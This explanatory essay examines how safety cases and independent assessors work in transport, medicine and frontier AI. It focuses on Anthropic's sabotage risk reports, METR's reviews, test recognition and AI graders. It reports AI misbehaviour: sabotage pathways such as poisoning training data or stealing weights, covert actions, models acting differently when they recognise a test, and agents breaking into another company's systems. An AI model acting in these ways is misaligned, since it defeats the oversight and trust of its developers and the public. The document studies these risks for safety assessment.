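| Regime | Who appoints and pays the assessor | What is judged | Evidence asked for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | A public authority reviews the case; the manufacturer chooses where to apply and usually pays | The driving system and the manufacturer's safety management | Safety case, simulation, track and road tests, reports from service | The approval authority |
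| AV STEP | The applicant obtains the assessment | The safety case and conformity with industry standards | The assessor's summary, operating data and later reports | NHTSA, on admission to the programme only |
| TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo | A private auditor; terms not published | The processes behind the safety case | Policy documents and staff interviews | Waymo decides on deployment |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government assesses applications | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and lawfully | Details depend on the principles and regulations | The Secretary of State |
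| EU railway safety method | The company proposing the change, in most cases | The risk assessment and its results | Codes of practice, comparison with a similar system or explicit risk estimates | The company, with public authorisation for some systems |
| FDA, infusion pumps | The FDA's own reviewers; the manufacturer pays a fee | Whether the pump is as safe and effective as one already on sale | Assurance case, tests and studies of use | The FDA |
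| NHS clinical safety | The manufacturer and the hospital each appoint an officer | Clinical hazards of the software and of its local use | Hazard log and clinical safety case report | Each organisation for its own part |

Strict requirements do not always come with a strong assessor. The UN rules forbid a vehicle to cause collisions but leave the authority to decide what counts as enough evidence, while the railway method gives precise failure rates but lets the company choose its assessor and disagree with her. A town licensing the shuttle could combine the strengths of these systems by setting a numerical limit as the railways do, keeping the assessor's appointment and the decision in public hands as the FDA does, and having the bus operator write its own case for local conditions, as an English hospital must.

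The shuttle's safety case has no argument about setting off from stops, and this gap is a useful test of any such design. An auditor who looks only at procedures would probably miss it, because the company could have followed its procedures perfectly and still left the argument out. An engineer comparing the shuttle with an existing vehicle might also miss it, because human drivers look around before pulling away and nobody had to write that down. The people who run buses on the route are the most likely to raise it, so the town should have them read the hazard list before the assessor begins.

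## How the criteria apply to general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. The company that develops a model usually writes the safety case and designs and runs the tests. It also mostly decides for itself whether to release the model, whereas the shuttle company needed the town's permission.

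*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator receives it. These stages give little protection if one company controls all three. The practice is also young, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about such cases "nascent".

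### Open-ended use and missing field history

An assessor can list the shuttle's hazards by walking along its one route, but nobody can do this for a model that millions of people use for any purpose they choose. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers train models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what the models can do. There is often no agreed right answer to test against. A supplier may also change its model without notice, which invalidates the evidence for a product that another company has built on it.

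Field history provides evidence about common faults but very little about the worst ones. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the formula used for the shuttle, showing from experience alone that the risk is below this limit would take about 30 million years without such an event. Having millions of users doesn't reduce that time, because the limit applies to the whole deployment.

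Developers have often relied on "inability" arguments, which claim that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Tests can support this claim while models are weak, but the argument stops holding as models become more capable.

### Anthropic's report on sabotage

The most closely documented assessment so far is of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) examined "sabotage risk", the risk that the model's own misaligned actions (those that conflict with its developer's intentions) would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

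Anthropic had planned to argue separately that the model could not commit sabotage, that it did not want to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, explains why this failed in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Current models can already do some quite scary things without monitoring, nobody could rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to argue convincingly that staff would catch sabotage. The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model poisoning the training data of future models or stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and argued for each that the risk was low. Most of the work was asking who would notice a strange action, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. It took six months and involved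 hundreds of people.

Three general claims support the arguments about the pathways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed them from outside.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work | Capability tests, basic errors in daily use, similarity to earlier models | Agreed |
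| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Three tests of sabotage skills, similarity to earlier models | Mostly agreed |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across conversations | An audit of its behaviour before release, monitoring afterwards | Mostly agreed |

One of the sabotage tests gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without being caught. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic warned that better prompting might bring out more skill. This caveat is important for any inability argument, because the argument claims that the model could not succeed with any prompt, while a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed with the prompt used.

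The report also has two weaknesses that an assessor should notice before reading the evidence. First, it came out in late October 2025, five months after the release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model. By then Anthropic had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. Second, it had no threshold to meet. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a level fixed in advance. The label is honest for a pilot, but without a threshold nobody can say what result would have been a failure.

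The report is better than many conventional safety cases at setting out when to reopen the decision. Anthropic listed conditions that would call its conclusions into doubt, including a new model with five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a risky use in which fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing.

### What METR could see and where it disagreed

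Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had not written the report, reviewed it first. The team had access to the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many results. According to Bowman, it disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Its members work for Anthropic, so they are in the same position as the shuttle company's in-house safety team.

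According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from the behavioural audit and some internal evidence about the model's capabilities. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests during training. METR then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one volunteer's account provides only limited verification of a large company's answers.

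The most valuable discovery came from a follow-up question. Models like Opus 4 write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading it. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication, revised the report and said the exchange had helped speed up changes in how it trains models. A reviewer who accepted the first answer without asking for details would have missed the problem.

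METR agreed that the risk was low. Its final review still listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier version. The significant ones were:

- The model might hide a bad goal without reasoning about it in writing, so clean chains of thought were weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.
- The model's ability to recognise tests might have affected the behavioural audit more than Anthropic allowed.
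- For some pathways, mainly sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions.

Some of the minor issues are typical problems of relevance. Anthropic had cited how easily users can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability. METR replied that this was almost irrelevant to whether a model can complete complex tasks reliably. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

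Anthropic now produces such reports regularly, and METR has reviewed several. METR (2026) assessed the section on the risks of automated research in the February 2026 report. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, mainly because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### What METR says about its own independence

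METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. By Koopman's test, this arrangement is much better than a fee from the developer, though a company could still withdraw the free access.

METR depended on Anthropic mostly for access. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's 2025 text before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, and reports that Anthropic changed nothing and that the review did not alter METR's conclusions. But METR said at the time that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to manipulate the review. METR had criticised Anthropic's argument and had not built one of its own.

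In early 2026 METR ran a pilot that examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. None of the companies could veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and how hard METR pushed back on redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main finding. Few assessors in any industry disclose this much, but the published report may still be somewhat less critical of the companies than a report by an assessor with a legal right of entry.

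### Safety cases for training

Most of these assessments concern a finished model, but some harm can occur before the model is finished. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

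OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies safety cases to training, a stage earlier than release. Evidence is harder to get at this stage because there is no model to test before training starts. The case has to rest on forecasts, experience with earlier models, and the strength of the barriers and monitoring around the new one. Evidence about the barriers is the most direct, since engineers can test them in advance by attacking them. The case also needs conditions for stopping the run, because the model halfway through training may be quite different from the one expected.

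Outsiders have begun to examine OpenAI's safeguards, but OpenAI still decides whether to train and release its models. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI accompanied them on site. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

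### When a model recognises the test

A test of behaviour is relevant only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A language model may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave differently as a result, whereas the shuttle cannot recognise a test track and drive better on it.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception, then counted "covert actions", such as withholding relevant information from the user. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But after training, the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the chains of thought, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they did not. The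 researchers therefore could not rule out that recognising tests explained part of the improvement.

In about 5% of the conversations in its automated audit of Opus 4, Anthropic found clear written signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The system card for Sonnet 4.5, published a few months later, reported about 13%. The audits differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Both are minimums because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

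A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean test record. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 of every 100 conversations it takes to be real, and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 test conversations, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through them all without misbehaving. If it recognises 950 of them, the chance is about 60%, and the assessor would see the same clean record as if it had recognised none.

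Anthropic and METR disagreed about how hard it would be for Opus 4 to hide misalignment in this way. Anthropic argued that the model would have to recognise hundreds of varied scenarios as tests almost without fail and never give itself away, which seemed beyond its abilities. METR replied that recognising a test might be a simple habit, learned through reward, that needs no visible reasoning. In that case, evidence that the model is bad at complex plots would not support Anthropic's argument. METR still thought serious hidden misalignment unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the limits of this one.

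Anthropic's next report of this kind, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, states as a separate claim that the model could not undermine the behavioural audit. This structure is better because a reviewer can challenge the assumption directly. METR (2026) did so, and its main disagreement was again that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the audit.

Several kinds of backing evidence would help:

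- *Comparison with real use.* The developer checks whether behaviour changes after release. Anthropic saw no major change with earlier models, which is useful evidence about frequent behaviour but says little about a model waiting for a rare opportunity.
- *A recognition test.* Researchers mix real conversations with test ones and measure how well the model tells them apart. METR suggests training a copy to do this as well as possible, since the ordinary model may not show its full ability.
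- *Changing the belief.* Researchers make the model more or less inclined to think it is in a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did, and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried a version of this on Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising tests, and bad behaviour sometimes increased.
- *A planted saboteur.* One team trains a model to misbehave and another tries to catch it with the normal audit. Anthropic has tested its pre-release audits in this way. The planted behaviour has to be subtle, because METR found it unsurprising that auditors had caught the broad, easily triggered faults in Anthropic's earlier trials.

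Changing the belief is the most informative of these because it tests whether recognition affects the result. Recognition that has no effect on behaviour does not weaken the safety case.

### Models that grade other models

A behavioural audit can produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other models to run and score the tests. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did this alone or alongside others. Claude models also helped to monitor internal use and review code, and Opus 4 itself was among the reviewers for a time.

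Models from one developer may share blind spots, since they learn from similar data by similar methods. They may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. The problem is the same as with the mislabelled shuttle images, except that, in the worst case, a misaligned grader could deliberately pass a misaligned successor.

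Anthropic based its trust in the graders mainly on dozens of hours of human review, and partly on the fact that Sonnet 3.7 had behaved as expected in wide use. Human review is the right kind of backing evidence, but the number of hours doesn't measure how many faults the graders missed. Suppose a grader flags 20 of 10,000 conversations, and people read a random 300 of the rest and find no faults. At 95% confidence, the grader could have missed faults in up to 1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 100, five times as many as it flagged.

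Planting faults is more efficient. If people insert 300 conversations with known misbehaviour and the grader flags them all, it probably misses less than 1% of faults of that kind. METR recommended checking Anthropic's monitors against models trained to misbehave or incidents that people had found. But the planted faults must resemble the real danger. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

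A second grader from another developer adds some diversity, and people should read every conversation on which the two disagree. It would not catch an error that both graders make, so people still need to read some of the conversations that both graders passed.

### How to state confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument that a model is not capable enough to give dangerous help to cyber attackers. They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but trying to do so improved the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. Their version uses language models in place of the experts.

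Anyone can rerun such a panel of simulated experts and read its reasoning, which is rarely possible with human experts. But the panel may produce the same wrong answer every time. Ten simulated experts that share one model are more like one expert asked ten times than ten separate experts, so their agreement should not raise an assessor's confidence much. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters so that developers investigate the most important first. This is easier to adopt because it doesn't need accurate probabilities.

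When the estimated risk of a catastrophe is very low, the chance that the safety argument is wrong can easily add more to the overall risk than the estimate does. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% confident in a case for a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, and thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the case were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900,000, eleven times the claimed risk. Safety arguments for general-purpose AI models are too new for anyone to justify 99.9% confidence in them.

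Anthropic did not give a probability because its staff did not think the pathways were understood well enough to agree on one. METR graded each issue as minor, significant or critical, according to whether it would change the conclusion. Grading issues this way is probably the most useful approach for now. A single critical issue is enough to reject the conclusion. However, readers cannot tell from the grades how close three significant issues came to adding up to a critical one.

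### Audit promises and audit laws

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

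Anthropic and OpenAI separately promised to host evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise, and in October it began giving a METR team this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has six people, with company laptops and office space. The terms of METR's work have changed considerably in a year and vary between companies.

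| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, selected internal evidence, written answers, one formal interview | Anthropic reviewed the text first and made no changes |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models and information about their use | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but could not veto the report |
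| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot block publication but can request removal of listed kinds of information; METR may say what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees |

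The last arrangement is close to the terms recommended for the shuttle's assessor, but it does not cover every reviewer. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so its silence does not necessarily mean it approves.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that rule, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory. That objection does not cover a fee for the evaluation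 itself. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, and a field that relied on donations alone would probably stay small. As in Gujarat, a pool that no single developer controls could pay evaluators without this conflict of interest.

Legislation could make audits compulsory, but existing law requires less than has been promised. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. It also prohibits materially false statements about such risks. It does not require an audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

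Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405 both address audits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but certification did not keep the auditors in Gujarat honest. An audit law therefore also needs rules on who appoints the auditor, what other business the auditor may do with the developer, who may read the report, and whether the developer may release the model after a negative finding.
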